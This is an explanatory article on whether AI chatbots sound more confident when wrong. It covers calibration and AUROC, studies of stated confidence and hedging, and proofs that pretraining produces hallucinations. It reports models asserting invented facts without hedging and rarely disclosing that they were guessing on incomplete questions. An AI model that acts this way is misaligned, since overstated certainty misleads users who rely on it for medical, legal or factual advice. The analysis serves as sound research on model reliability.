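# Overconfidence in AI advisory systems: how training rewards and gaps in retrieval produce confident errors

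## What it means for an advisor to be more confident when wrong

Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on large language models, programs that learn from very large collections of text and answer questions in ordinary prose. Many people now consult these chatbots about health, law and schoolwork, and some of the advice is false. Researchers use the term hallucination, which OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* defines as a plausible but false statement from a model. A hallucination usually reads as smoothly as a correct answer. Some people make a stronger claim, that models sound more confident when they are wrong than when they are right. The headline of Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* is a loose version of this claim, but none of the studies in the article compares the confidence of right and wrong answers.

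In a small test in November 2025, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked three chatbots what the acronym PGGB stands for, and all three gave a typical confident error (*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Nature, 2026). ChatGPT, running GPT-5, offered "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth" as one of the most common meanings. Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered "Privately Held Global Growth and Income Fund", which does not fit the four letters, and said the fund was listed on the New York Stock Exchange. DeepSeek answered "Perfect Guard Group Buy". A diagram in the paper gives the meaning as "Production Guild of Great Britain". None of the chatbots searched the web, asked for context or replied "I don't know". ChatGPT began by cautioning that acronyms have several meanings, but its reply cast no doubt on the one it had invented.

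Three wrong answers are enough to show that confident errors happen, but not that errors are *more* confident than correct answers, because there are no correct answers here to compare them with.

### How developers build an assistant, and where its confidence shows

Developers first pretrain a model to predict the next word in a large body of text. Given the words "Adam Tauman Kalai was born on", the pretrained model assigns a probability to every continuation, and it will complete the sentence with a date whether or not that birthday appeared in its training text. Kalai and colleagues prove that pretraining creates a pressure towards false statements about rare facts even if every training sentence is true.

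In post-training, developers turn the text predictor into an assistant by training it further on example conversations, human ratings of its answers, and tasks with checkable results. This removes many of the errors, but Kalai and colleagues argue that others remain because most of the tests developers use to compare models score "I don't know" as zero, the same as a wrong answer.

When somebody asks a question, retrieval software searches the web or a document collection and adds the passages it finds to the model's input, so that the model can answer from them instead of from what it learned in training. The PGGB answers were produced without retrieval.

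A researcher can measure the finished system's confidence in three ways: by the probabilities the model gives to its own words, by the certainty it reports when asked, and by its hedges, such as an unprompted "probably" or "might" in the answer. Tao, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models*, measured all three in 80 models on a hard multiple-choice exam. They took the geometric mean of the word probabilities in each response, had the model report a numerical confidence with its answer, and measured hedging by having a second model score how doubtful the answer sounded. Hedges predicted correctness best overall. Part of this advantage is an artefact of the smallest models, which often ignored the instructions. The scoring model marked their malformed answers as doubtful, and many of those answers were wrong anyway.

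The three signals can differ widely. Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues (2026), in *When Confidence Fails*, gave models medical questions from which they had removed the correct option. LLaMA-3, a small open model, stated 97% confidence on average, while its word probabilities gave the option it picked only 28%. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) found that, for the same answers, stated confidence can look better or worse than word probabilities depending on how one measures them. The popular claim is about tone, and a person reading an ordinary chatbot reply sees only the hedges. Most of the medical studies discussed below ask the model for a number, so their results bear on tone indirectly.

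### Calibration, overconfidence and AUROC

Calibration is agreement between confidence and accuracy. When a calibrated weather forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain on many days, it rains on about 70% of them. Likewise, a calibrated model is right on 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence. Researchers measure miscalibration with the expected calibration error. They group answers by confidence, take the gap between confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps, weighting each by the number of answers in its group.

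Overconfidence is a cruder measure, calculated as average confidence minus average accuracy. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) found average confidence of 88% and average accuracy of 79% across 11 models, an overconfidence of 9 percentage points.

AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures how well confidence sorts right answers from wrong ones. If every right answer is paired with every wrong answer, AUROC is the share of pairs in which the right answer has the higher confidence. A tie counts as half, the convention in *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (2026). A score of 1 means perfect sorting, 0.5 means confidence sorts them no better than chance, and anything below 0.5 means wrong answers tend to get more confidence than right ones.

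Suppose three advisors answer the same 100 questions and each gets 70 right. Advisor A states 90% confidence in every answer. Advisor B states 95% when right and 80% when wrong, and advisor C states 80% when right and 95% when wrong.

| Advisor | Mean confidence | Overconfidence | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (always 90%) | 90% | 20 points | 20 points | 0.5 |
| B (95% right, 80% wrong) | 90.5% | 20.5 points | 27.5 points | 1 |
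| C (80% right, 95% wrong) | 84.5% | 14.5 points | 42.5 points | 0 |

The mean confidence for B is (70 × 95 + 30 × 80) / 100, and the means for A and C are calculated the same way. AUROC compares each right answer with each wrong one, which gives 70 × 30 = 2,100 pairs. All the pairs are ties for A. The right answer has the higher confidence in every pair for B and in none for C.

Ranking these advisors by overconfidence gives the wrong order. C's confidence is actively misleading, yet it has the lowest overconfidence. B has the highest, even though a client who accepted only B's answers with confidence above 90% would get 70 correct answers and no errors. Measuring calibration error exposes C's problem but still ranks A above B. Tao and colleagues found the same mismatch in real models, where well-calibrated models were not reliably good at separating correct answers from errors by confidence.

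People can also confuse the two kinds of measure when they discuss training. Kalai and colleagues hold that pretrained models are roughly calibrated and expect post-trained ones to be less so, while Tao and colleagues found lower calibration error and higher AUROC in the post-trained versions of one model family, Qwen3, than in the pretrained versions. The conflict is partly verbal, because Kalai and colleagues are referring to the probability a model spreads over whole texts, and Tao and colleagues to its confidence in a particular exam answer.

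### Three readings of the claim

"More confident when wrong" can mean that confidence exceeds accuracy (overconfidence), is the same for right and wrong answers (flat confidence), or is higher for wrong answers (inverted confidence). All three advisors are overconfident, but only A has flat confidence and only C has inverted confidence.

There is plenty of evidence of overconfidence, but it is not universal. *Self-Reported Confidence of Large Language Models in Gastroenterology* (2025) tested 48 models and found that average confidence exceeded average accuracy. Tahermazandarani and colleagues found an exception in GPT-5, which had 81% confidence and 83% accuracy on ordinary medical questions. Overconfidence also varies with difficulty. Michael and colleagues had models guess a person's age at death and state the chance that the guess was within a given number of years. For a one-year margin,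 the models averaged 34% confidence but had a 10% chance of success. For a twenty-year margin, they averaged 81% confidence and had a 92% chance. Overconfidence was therefore worst where errors were most common. But confidence still fell steeply as the task got harder, though less than accuracy did, so these results do not show inversion.

Models also commonly state nearly the same confidence whether they are right or wrong. According to *Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions*, stated confidence usually lies between 80 and 100, and small models in particular keep it high regardless of accuracy. *Patient-Facing Radiology Communication with LLMs* found a correlation of at most 0.12 between stated certainty and accuracy. One model, Grok, rated its certainty 10 out of 10 on 69% of its answers. In the gastroenterology study, all 48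 models had an AUROC below 0.7.

A model can be highly confident in most of its wrong answers without being more confident when it is wrong. In *Performance of the Large Language Models on the Chinese National Nurse Licensure Examination*, GPT-4o attached high confidence to 67 of its 71 wrong answers (94%) and 165 of its 166 right answers (99%). It was highly confident in nearly all its answers, but slightly less often in the wrong ones.

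Another version of the claim, that models are "most overconfident when wrong", needs no evidence, because a wrong answer has an accuracy of zero and any confidence attached to it is excess. Advisor A states 90% confidence in every answer, so it is 90 points overconfident on each of its 30 errors and 10 points underconfident on each of its correct answers. Even B, the ideal sorter, is 80 points overconfident on errors and 5 points underconfident on the rest. The same arithmetic applies to counts of "confident errors". Tahermazandarani and colleagues report that 49.8% of the answers from Mistral-7B, another small open model, were wrong with high confidence. The model was wrong on 50.2% of the questions and stated 99% confidence on average, so its rate of confident errors is nearly the same as its overall error rate.

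Inversion is the only reading under which a confident tone would be evidence against an answer. It would also be easy to exploit once known, because a client could reverse advisor C's confidence and have an advisor as useful as B. *Confidence-Based Adaptive Retrieval Fails Where It Matters Most* (2026) tested this reversal on real data. Three confidence signals, all read from the first word of the answer, had AUROCs of 0.77 to 0.89 on two medical question sets and 0.45 to 0.47 on a harder one. Reversing the scores on the harder set did not help, because the ordering was close to random. An AUROC slightly under 0.5 is usually better described as flat confidence than as inversion.

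### How pooling creates and hides inversions

Whether an inversion appears can depend on which answers a researcher throws together. In the made-up figures below, each separate group contains 100 answers.

| Group | Right answers | Wrong answers | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong model | 90, at 72% confidence | 10, at 68% | 1 |
| Weak model | 40, at 92% | 60, at 90% | 1 |
| Both models pooled | 130, mean 78% | 70, mean 87% | 0.41 |
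| One model, easy questions | 90, at 90% | 10, at 95% | 0 |
| Same model, hard questions | 40, at 60% | 60, at 65% | 0 |
| Easy and hard pooled | 130, mean 81% | 70, mean 69% | 0.59 |

In the upper half, each model is more confident in all of its right answers than in any of its wrong ones, yet the pooled wrong answers have higher confidence than the pooled right ones. This happens because the weak model is more confident about everything and makes most of the errors. In the lower half, the model is more confident when wrong on both easy and hard questions, but the pooled results show the opposite because it is less confident on hard questions overall. This kind of reversal is called Simpson's paradox.

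A group of models can be more confident on average when wrong, even if most of the individual models are more confident when right. *Benchmarking the Confidence of Large Language Models in Answering Clinical Questions* (Omar, Agbareia and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 models, since superseded, on 1,965 clinical questions. The weaker models were generally more confident. Qwen2-7B had an average confidence of 76% and an accuracy of 46%, while GPT-4o had an average confidence of 63% and an accuracy of 74%. Eight of the twelve models were more confident when right. But pooling all the answers, with each model weighted by how many it got right and wrong, gives a very slightly higher average confidence for wrong answers (74.1%) than for right ones (73.7%). *Do Code Models Suffer from the Dunning-Kruger Effect?* (2025) found a similar pattern among six models answering programming questions, with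 the weaker ones overestimating their performance. This pattern helps identify which models to distrust, but it doesn't show whether any one model is more confident when it is wrong.

Pooling answers across questions more often overstates than understates how well a model's confidence separates good answers from bad ones. *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* compared repeated attempts by the same model at the same question, and a score based on word probabilities had an AUROC of only 0.58. Pooled over all questions, the AUROC was 0.80, because about 99% of the pairs were answers to different questions. The score therefore mostly picks up which questions are hard. That can still help a user decide what to double-check, but it is a weaker ability than telling a good answer from a bad one.

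Comparisons between models have a related fault. If two models always give 90% confidence, but one is right 70% of the time and the other 85%, their calibration errors are 20 and 5 points, though they express confidence identically. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Calibration Rankings Reverse*, derive the general rule that a model with constant confidence q and accuracy a has a calibration error of |a − q|. When they compared models at matched accuracy, the one that had looked better calibrated often no longer did.

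Researchers have found inversions even when they take these precautions. *Estimating Uncertainty of Omnimodal Large Language Models via External Omnimodal Embeddings* (2026) separates four question types for this reason. On the audio questions, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite was less likely to be right when its repeated answers agreed with one another. Higher stated confidence also went with lower accuracy under one of three ways of asking for it, but not under the other two. A second model, MiniCPM, showed no inversion on any of these signals for the same audio questions.

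## Two experiments on whether wrong answers sound surer

Two studies from 2026 compared the confidence of right and wrong answers and found opposite results. Mason and Anand (2026), in *Epistemic Observability in Language Models*, reported that open models, which anyone can download and run, state more confidence in their fabrications than in their correct answers. The AUROCs were 0.28 to 0.36, which would be a clear inversion. Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026), in *Wrong with Confidence*, tested five larger open models and found hedges in 24.7% of wrong answers and 11.1% of right ones, so the wrong answers sounded slightly less sure.

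The hedging study documents its method much more fully, so its result is easier to trust. The two results probably differ mostly because Mason and Anand asked about many things that do not exist.

### Stated confidence in real and invented subjects

Mason and Anand tested models from four families (OLMo-3, Llama-3.1, Qwen3 and Mistral) on five types of question, and asked them "How confident are you in this answer?"

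| Question type | Example | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Common facts | The capital of France | Moderate |
| Odd truths | A day on Venus is longer than its year | Moderate |
| Plausible fabrications | A syndrome with a made-up name | Highest |
| Obvious fabrications | A wholly invented treaty | Unclear |
| Unknowable matters | When it will rain next Thursday | Lower |

They attribute the inversion to training that favours fluent text. A model can easily write an invented detail fluently but may hesitate when recalling an obscure true one. They also report the inversion both in base models, which have had only pretraining, and in models trained to follow instructions. If that holds, post-training cannot be the only cause.

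The evidence for the inversion is limited, though. Mason and Anand give the range of AUROCs and describe the pattern in words, but they don't report the number of questions, the confidence scale, separate results for each model or averages for each question type. They also overstate the result when they write that models are most confident "precisely when they are fabricating", because with an AUROC of 0.28, the correct answer still has the higher confidence in roughly 28% of pairs.

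They describe a second experiment in far more detail, but it did not measure stated confidence. They put 200 questions to each of four small models with 4 to 8 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. The largest open models have hundreds of billions. Half of the questions had an answer, of which 80 were ordinary ones about geography, history, science and mathematics, and 20 were about odd truths. The other half had no answer, with 25 questions each on fictional people or papers, fictional historical events, unknowable matters and invented citations.

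Mason and Anand also computed each answer's entropy, which measures how widely the model spreads its probability over the possible next words and is low when the model strongly favours one. Entropy separated the answerable questions from the unanswerable ones with an AUROC of 0.757. It apparently pointed in the right direction in the same four families whose stated confidence was misleading. The only reason for doubt is that the captions of two charts in the paper disagree about whether fabrications have higher or lower entropy than facts.

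 Invented citations were an exception: the models wrote made-up references with less hesitation than real ones.

Mason and Anand measured entropy in five more models, the largest being DeepSeek-V3 with 671 billion parameters, but did not report stated confidence for these. Their evidence of inversion therefore covers only the original four families. The paper's theorems about what a reader can detect from text alone do not depend on that evidence.

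### How the choice of questions could produce the inversion

In a test like this, most fabrications come from questions about invented subjects, and most correct answers come from questions about real ones. The AUROC then largely compares invented subjects with real ones, so pooling the questions can give a misleading result.

Suppose a model answers 100 questions about real subjects. It gets 90 right, with 70% confidence, and 10 wrong, with 60% confidence. It also answers 100 questions about invented subjects. In 25 cases it correctly replies that the subject does not exist, with 90% confidence, and in the other 75 it makes something up, with 85% confidence. For both kinds of subject, the model is more confident when it is right. Yet the AUROC over all 200 answers is 0.31, which is within the range that Mason and Anand report. They did not publish separate AUROCs for real and invented subjects,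 so it is unknown whether this happened in their experiment.

The labels are another reason for doubt. In the entropy experiment, Mason and Anand calculated AUROC by whether the question was answerable, not by whether the model's response was correct. The models responded correctly 75.8% of the time, where declining an unanswerable question counts as correct. Even if they got all 400 answerable questions right, they must also have responded correctly to about 206 of the 400 unanswerable ones, which is more than half of that group.

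Mason and Anand do not specify whether they scored stated confidence with the same labels. If they did, a model that was 95% sure that a made-up syndrome does not exist would have counted towards the inversion. They acknowledge a similar problem with entropy, which is low for both practised refusals and confident correct answers.

The finding could still matter even if the questions produced it. People sometimes ask about things that don't exist, for example after mishearing the name of a drug, and a model that is surer about the imaginary drug than about a real one is a hazard to them. But the finding would then apply only to invented subjects, and it would give somebody who asks mostly about real things no reason to treat high confidence as a warning.

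### Hedges in ordinary answers

Sadi and colleagues studied the wording that users see when no one asks for a confidence rating. They registered their hypotheses and analysis plan before scoring any responses, which leaves less room to pick a favourable analysis afterwards. They tested Gemma 3 27B, Gemma 4 31B, gpt-oss-120b, Qwen3-Next-80B and Nemotron 3 Super.

Each model answered 142 factual questions in two forms, one complete and one without the main person or thing it was about. "Of which tribe of Red Indians was Geronimo a chief?" became "Of which tribe was this chief?" The correct answer stayed the same. Each complete question is compared with its own incomplete version, so a difference in difficulty between two separate sets of questions cannot explain the results.

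The sensible reply to the shortened question is to ask which chief. The models asked for clarification or declined on 33.7% of the incomplete questions and answered the rest. Of the answers they gave, 39.1% were wrong for the complete versions and 52.0% for the incomplete ones. They disclosed that they were guessing in only 27 of the 471 answers to incomplete questions, by naming the subject they had assumed or noting that something was missing.

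Two of the researchers rated the wording of each answer on a three-level scale. Phrases such as "I think" and "might" counted as hedged, and words such as "definitely" counted as assertive. Everything else went in the middle level, including plain statements and softer qualifiers such as "likely".

The hedges pointed in the useful direction. The difference also survived a regression that gives every question and every model its own baseline, in which the odds of a hedge were 2.45 times as high for wrong answers (95% confidence interval 1.53 to 3.93). That makes it unlikely that the result comes from pooling cautious models with confident ones. The same pattern appears in each half of the data:

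| Questions | Wrong answers with a hedge | Right answers with a hedge |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 22.3% | 8.2% |
| Incomplete | 27.3% | 16.4% |
| All | 24.7% | 11.1% |

But few answers were hedged, and 75.3% of the wrong ones had no hedge. Based on the published percentages, about 200 of the roughly 1,170 answers contained a hedge, and about 130 of those were wrong. A user who discarded every hedged answer would reduce the error rate only from 44% to 40%.

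This is why the AUROC is only 0.56. In about 70% of random pairs of one right and one wrong answer, either both answers have a hedge or neither does, so hedging cannot distinguish them. Only the wrong answer has a hedge in about 22% of pairs, and only the right one does in about 8%. A hedge is therefore a fair sign that an answer may be wrong, but the absence of one is weak evidence that the answer is right.

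The models also didn't hedge much more when they had to guess what the question was about. Among wrong answers, hedging rose from 22.3% to 27.3%, a difference small enough that it could be due to chance (p = 0.27).

Sadi and colleagues predicted that a model would still sound sure of itself when wrong, and they consider the prediction confirmed. The prediction can hold even if correct answers sound surer still. The study found a weak tendency for correct answers to sound surer than wrong ones, although the title *Wrong with Confidence* could easily suggest the reverse.

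### Problems with the hedging data

The largest of the difficulties Sadi and colleagues report concerns the labels. Both raters had marked many requests for clarification as wrong answers, although the scoring rules treated them as abstentions. Before the analysis, the researchers relabelled 247 of the 1,420 factual responses in an AI-assisted review, and they published both sets of labels.

The correction matters for the hedging result because replies such as "I'm not sure which team you're referring to" clearly express doubt. Leaving them among the wrong answers would probably have made hedges look like a better guide to errors than they are. The researchers had released an earlier version of the study with the uncorrected figures, which the new ones replace.

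The raters also had to score the wording twice. Their agreement was mediocre the first time, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.498 (0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement). After rereading the definitions, they scored the wording again and agreed on all 359 responses that both had rated. Perfect agreement is surprising for a judgement about tone, and may mean that the raters had settled on a mechanical rule, such as looking for particular words. Such a rule would make the count repeatable but miss subtler signs of doubt. A reader who counts "likely" as a hedge would also find fewer than 75.3% of the errors unhedged.

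Some features of the test may have affected how often the models hedged. The researchers instructed them to answer "accurately and concisely", and the instruction to be concise may have led them to drop qualifications. The researchers also turned reasoning off or down to the lowest setting. Fourteen questions referred to multiple-choice options that were not included in the prompt. Errors still rise on incomplete questions when these fourteen are excluded, but the researchers report no equivalent check for hedges.

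These faults make the exact percentages uncertain, but they are less likely to have reversed the direction of the result. That could have happened only if the raters missed hedges mainly in correct answers.

### Stated confidence in commercial models

Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026) provide a third comparison in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*. Like Mason and Anand, they asked for a confidence number, but only about real people. They tested GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2 without web search.

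The researchers built 2,925 questions from pairs of scientists with similar careers. Each question describes a person in terms that broadly fit both scientists, then adds a fact that rules one of them out. One question describes a theoretical physicist who gave the Gibbs lectures and belonged to the Royal Society but never received the Nobel Prize in Physics, so the model has to choose Edward Witten over Albert Einstein.

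| Model and setting | Error rate | Mean confidence when right | Mean confidence when wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, low reasoning | 23.9% | 72.2% | 62.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, high reasoning | 6.2% | 88.1% | 74.2% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 Chat | 37.2% | 84.9% | 84.9% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 Reasoner | 10.6% | 92.8% | 86.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, low reasoning | 2.5% | 97.4% | 76.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, high reasoning | 3.2% | 99.2% | 92.6% |
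| GPT-5.2, low reasoning | 11.8% | 90.8% | 83.6% |
| GPT-5.2, high reasoning | 10.3% | 91.1% | 81.4% |

Average confidence was 6 to 21 points lower for wrong answers than for right ones in seven of the eight settings. The exception, DeepSeek Chat, was about equally confident in right and wrong answers and also made the most errors. Wrong answers did not have meaningfully higher confidence in any setting.

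The averages don't show how well a user could tell right answers from wrong ones by the model's confidence. A seven-point gap, such as GPT-5.2's at low reasoning, is enough to separate them well if confidence hardly varies within each group, but not if it varies a lot. Hu and colleagues don't report AUROCs for these confidence ratings. They interpret their results as showing that confidence separates right from wrong answers in some models, but not reliably across model families.

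Confidence is especially misleading when a user compares one model with another. Claude at low reasoning averaged 72% confidence on its correct answers, while DeepSeek Chat averaged 85% on its wrong ones. A user who believed the more confident model would tend to side with DeepSeek, which made considerably more errors.

Claude made many of the errors even though it knew the relevant facts. Hu and colleagues asked separately about the deciding fact for each scientist, such as whether Einstein received the Nobel Prize in Physics. In 61% of the cases where Claude at low reasoning chose the wrong scientist, it had answered both simpler questions correctly. Familiarity with both people may help keep confidence high even when the model combines the facts badly, though the study did not test this.

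### Why the results differ

| Study | Measure of confidence | Subjects | Models | Wrong answers compared with right ones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mason and Anand | Stated confidence | Real and invented | Four open families, probably small versions | More confident |
| Sadi and colleagues | Hedges | Real, with half the questions incomplete | Five open models of 27 billion parameters or more | Less confident |
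| Hu and colleagues | Stated confidence | Real | Four commercial model families | Less confident, or equal |

Whether a study used stated numbers or spontaneous wording cannot alone explain the disagreement, because Hu and colleagues also asked for numbers and found no inversion. The difference could still contribute, since a model may write an unhedged sentence and then give a low number when asked how sure it is. None of the three studies measured both signals on the same answers.

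Model size is a possible explanation, but other evidence counts against it. The small models in the medical studies mostly had flat confidence, which would put their AUROCs near 0.5, well above 0.36. Hu and colleagues also tried three uncertainty measures on the small Llama-3.1 8B model, using their questions about real scientists, and got AUROCs of 0.53 to 0.58, which are weak but not inverted. These measures did not use stated confidence, so the comparison is only suggestive.

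The most likely source of the inversion is therefore the invented subjects, or the way Mason and Anand labelled the responses to them. One could test this by asking both small and large models the same questions, counting a proper refusal as correct, and calculating AUROC separately for real and invented subjects. An AUROC well below 0.5 on the real subjects alone would strongly support the popular claim.

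### The claim that models use confident language 34% more often when wrong

Many articles cite a single statistic as evidence that wrong answers sound surer. According to Four Dots' *AI Hallucinations Are Costing Businesses $67.4 Billion a Year*, MIT researchers found in January 2025 that models were 34% more likely to use phrases such as "definitely" when generating incorrect information. Four Dots is a marketing agency that sells a tool for checking AI models against one another. Its article uses the same footnote number for the statistic and for HalluHard, an unrelated test of hallucination in conversations.

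An opinion piece in Irish Tech News also attributes the 34% figure to MIT researchers in January 2025, without naming a study. Yaseen's *Your AI Sounds Most Confident Right Before It's Wrong* repeats the figure without a source. None of the three gives the researchers' names, the models they tested or the number of answers they examined. No primary study with this result has been found, so the figure deserves no weight.

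Some real research resembles this claim. MIT News' *A better method for identifying overconfident LLMs* describes a technique for detecting confident errors rather than counting confident words. In January 2025, UC Irvine announced a study which found that people generally overestimated how accurate language models were. The Carnegie Mellon research in Axios' *AI is overconfident even when wrong, says report* (2025) found that models overestimate themselves, not that they sound surer when they are wrong. Any of these findings could have been garbled into the claim, though nothing shows that one was.

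Even a real 34% difference might do little to help a reader spot wrong answers. If 10% of correct answers contained a word like "definitely", 13.4% of wrong answers would, and the AUROC would be 0.48, close to the 0.5 expected by chance. Such words may be even rarer, since Sadi and colleagues found assertive wording in only 2.1% of wrong answers. At that rate, a 34% difference is about half a percentage point.

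## The rare-facts theorem and what it proves about false statements

The experiments above compare the confidence of right and wrong answers. Kalai, Nachum, Vempala and Zhang ask why a language model writes false statements at all, and they prove that pretraining alone is enough to cause some. Their proof first appeared in an OpenAI preprint in September 2025, and *Nature* published a revised version in April 2026. The proof covers only the errors and doesn't explain why models state them confidently.

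In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, Kalai and Vempala (2023) proved an earlier version of the theorem for a model that writes text without a question to answer. One of their examples is a sentence about who ate what for lunch, where, when and why. People often post such sentences, so a good text predictor should treat many of them as likely, but almost any one it makes up will be false. The newer proof adds questions and "I don't know" answers, and uses a different method based on a test of whether statements are valid.

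### The "is it valid?" test

Kalai and colleagues start with a set of plausible statements, each either valid or an error. "I don't know" counts as valid. They assume the training text contains no errors, since errors would probably only make the model worse.

In the test, a classifier sees one statement at a time and labels it valid or an error. Half the statements come from the same source as the training text, and the rest are picked uniformly at random from E, the set of possible errors. A pretrained model can serve as the classifier because it gives every statement a probability. It labels a statement valid if that probability is above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors, and an error otherwise.

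Theorem 1 connects how well the model labels statements with how often it writes false ones:

error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − |V|/|E| − δ

The error rate is the chance that a statement the model writes is false, and the misclassification rate is the share of labels in the test that are wrong. |V|/|E| is the number of valid statements divided by the number of false ones, so it is tiny when false statements far outnumber valid ones. The last term, δ, is the gap between the share of the model's output that lies above the probability threshold and the share of the training source that does.

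An imaginary world of 1,000 people illustrates the theorem. Every year has 365 days, so there are 1,000 true birthday statements and 364,000 false ones. Writers mention everyone's birthday equally often, so a model that has memorised the 800 birthdays in its training text gives each a probability of 1/1,000. It has no information about the other 200 people's birthdays, so it divides each person's 1/1,000 equally among the 365 dates, giving each date a probability of 1/365,000.

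That is just below the threshold of 1/364,000, so the model labels all 200 unseen birthdays as errors. These are a fifth of the true statements, which make up half the test, so the misclassification rate is 10%. Doubling that gives 20%. Subtracting the ratio |V|/|E|, which is 0.3 percentage points, and δ, which is zero, gives the theorem's lower bound on the error rate, 19.7%. The actual rate is 19.9%, because the model writes about an unseen person 20% of the time and then picks a wrong date in 364 cases out of 365.

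### The proof above and below the threshold

Above the threshold, the only mislabeled statements are false ones. False statements fill half of the test and are all equally common, so each makes up 1/(2|E|) of it. The model generates each false statement above the threshold with a probability of more than 1/|E|, which is over twice that share. Its rate of false output above the threshold is therefore at least double its misclassification rate there.

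Below the threshold, the wrong labels are on true statements to which the model assigns low probability. Suppose these make up 20% of the training source, and so 10% of the test. If δ is zero, 20% of the model's own output must also lie below the threshold. Very little of that output can be true, because the region contains at most |V| true statements, each with a probability of at most 1/|E|. Their total probability is at most |V|/|E|, and the rest of the 20% is false. If δ is not zero, the model may write up to δ less in this region, so the lower bound on false output also drops by δ. Adding the results for the two regions gives the theorem.

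Kalai and colleagues describe a small δ as a weak form of calibration, much weaker than agreement between confidence and accuracy. A model that gives every possible text the same probability has a δ of zero even though it has learned nothing. They expect pretraining to make δ small because, when δ is large, a simple adjustment would make the model better at predicting its training text. The adjustment multiplies all the probabilities above the threshold by a common factor, then rescales all probabilities so they sum to one. When this adjustment can no longer improve the model, δ is zero.

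A model can avoid errors if δ is large. The table compares the model above with two others in the same imaginary world.

| Model | Misclassification rate | δ | Lowest error rate the theorem allows | Actual error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spreads its guesses over all dates for unseen people | 10% | 0 | 19.7% | 19.9% |
| Only repeats the 800 birthdays it has seen | 10% | 20 points | 0% | 0% |
| Always writes "I don't know" | 50% | 100 points | 0% | 0% |

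The second and third models never write anything false, but they predict the training source poorly because they give zero probability to some or all of the birthdays in it. Post-training can make a model more like these two, which is why Kalai and colleagues expect it to reduce calibration. The theorem still holds for an assistant, but with a large δ it may guarantee nothing. In a December 2025 talk on the OpenAI paper, Vempala said that post-training could in principle eliminate hallucination. The paper attributes the hallucination that remains to tests that reward guessing.

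### Facts that appear only once

The facts missing from real training text are harder to count than the 200 birthdays above, so Theorem 3 uses the singleton rate, which one can count. This is the number of questions that the training data answers exactly once, divided by N, the total number of training examples.

The theorem applies to arbitrary facts, for which the right answer to each question is random and unrelated to the answers to other questions, so that no pattern helps. With a probability of at least 99%,

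error rate ≥ singleton rate − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where |E| is now the smallest number of wrong answers that any question has, which is 364 for birthdays.

The singleton rate works because of an estimator devised by Alan Turing. If many facts in a sample appear only once, the sample has probably missed many more. In the imaginary world, about 1,600 random mentions would cover roughly 800 of the 1,000 people, and about 320 of them would appear only once. Dividing 320 by 1,600 gives 20%, which is also the share of people who never appear.

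The model may remember all 320 birthdays it saw once. The theorem counts errors about people the model never read about, and the number of birthdays seen once is used only to estimate how many such people there are.

In the main step of their proof, Kalai and colleagues imagine that the answers to unseen questions are drawn after training. This is equivalent to the original setup because the training data contained no information about those answers. The model's labels for them are therefore no better than chance on average, however it distributes its probabilities. This makes the misclassification rate at least about half the share of unseen questions, and Theorem 1 multiplies that rate by 2, which gives the full share.

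In an example from Kalai and colleagues, if 20% of birthday facts appear once in the training data, a pretrained model should get at least 20% of birthday facts wrong. The 20% is a share of mentions, not of people. In the imaginary world, 40% of the people mentioned are mentioned only once. The error rate also gives more weight to questions that come up often.

The "at least 20%" also leaves out the correction terms. For birthdays, 2/|E| is about half a percentage point. The term with N is about 12 points for a million training examples and half a point for a billion. With δ at zero, a singleton rate of 20% therefore guarantees an error rate of at least about 8% with a million examples and 19% with a billion.

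No proof could raise this minimum error rate much, because Kalai and colleagues construct a calibrated model that comes close to it. The model stores every answer in its training data and picks uniformly at random among the possible answers to every other question. Its error rate is at most the sum of a value slightly below the singleton rate and a sampling term of 13/√N.

### Why capitals are safe and references are not

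Most national capitals appear many times in training text, so their singleton rate is close to zero and the theorem does not imply that models must make errors about them. In practice, models rarely get capitals wrong. However, a low singleton rate does not guarantee accuracy. Most publication titles should also appear repeatedly in training text, because authors list them on web pages and CVs and other people cite them, yet made-up references are among the best-known hallucinations.

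Kalai and colleagues suggest that a poor model may be to blame, because a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database does. Kalai and Vempala point out that a model's parameters must also encode many other kinds of information. They consider this a reason to consult a database when generating an answer, even a database built entirely from the training text.

Theorem 1 can cover such errors, because a classifier may do badly for reasons other than missing facts. Counting letters is another example. In ten separate trials reported in OpenAI's preprint, DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 when asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK". The correct answer is 1, and no obscure fact is involved. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning before answering, spelled the word letter by letter and counted correctly. According to the preprint, single letters are hard to count because models read text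 in chunks, such as D/EEP/SEE/K.

### An assertion does not show its probability

Neither theorem contains a term for stated confidence or hedges. In the imaginary world, once the model has named an unseen person, it gives each possible birthday a probability of 1/365, which is a good estimate because each date is right one time in 365. The software then picks one date at random and prints it. "She was born on 14 March" reads the same whether the model gave that date a probability of 1/365 or nearly 1. Here the reader sees an assured statement even though the model's probabilities were spread evenly across all the dates.

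This model gives probabilities near 1 to the birthdays it has memorized and 1/365 to the ones it makes up, which is the opposite of inverted confidence. The AUROC of its word probabilities is therefore almost 1, but the AUROC of its wording is 0.5 because it never hedges. The theorems are compatible with overconfident, flat or inverted confidence when the model is asked to state it as a number, so they are not evidence that models express more confidence when they are wrong.

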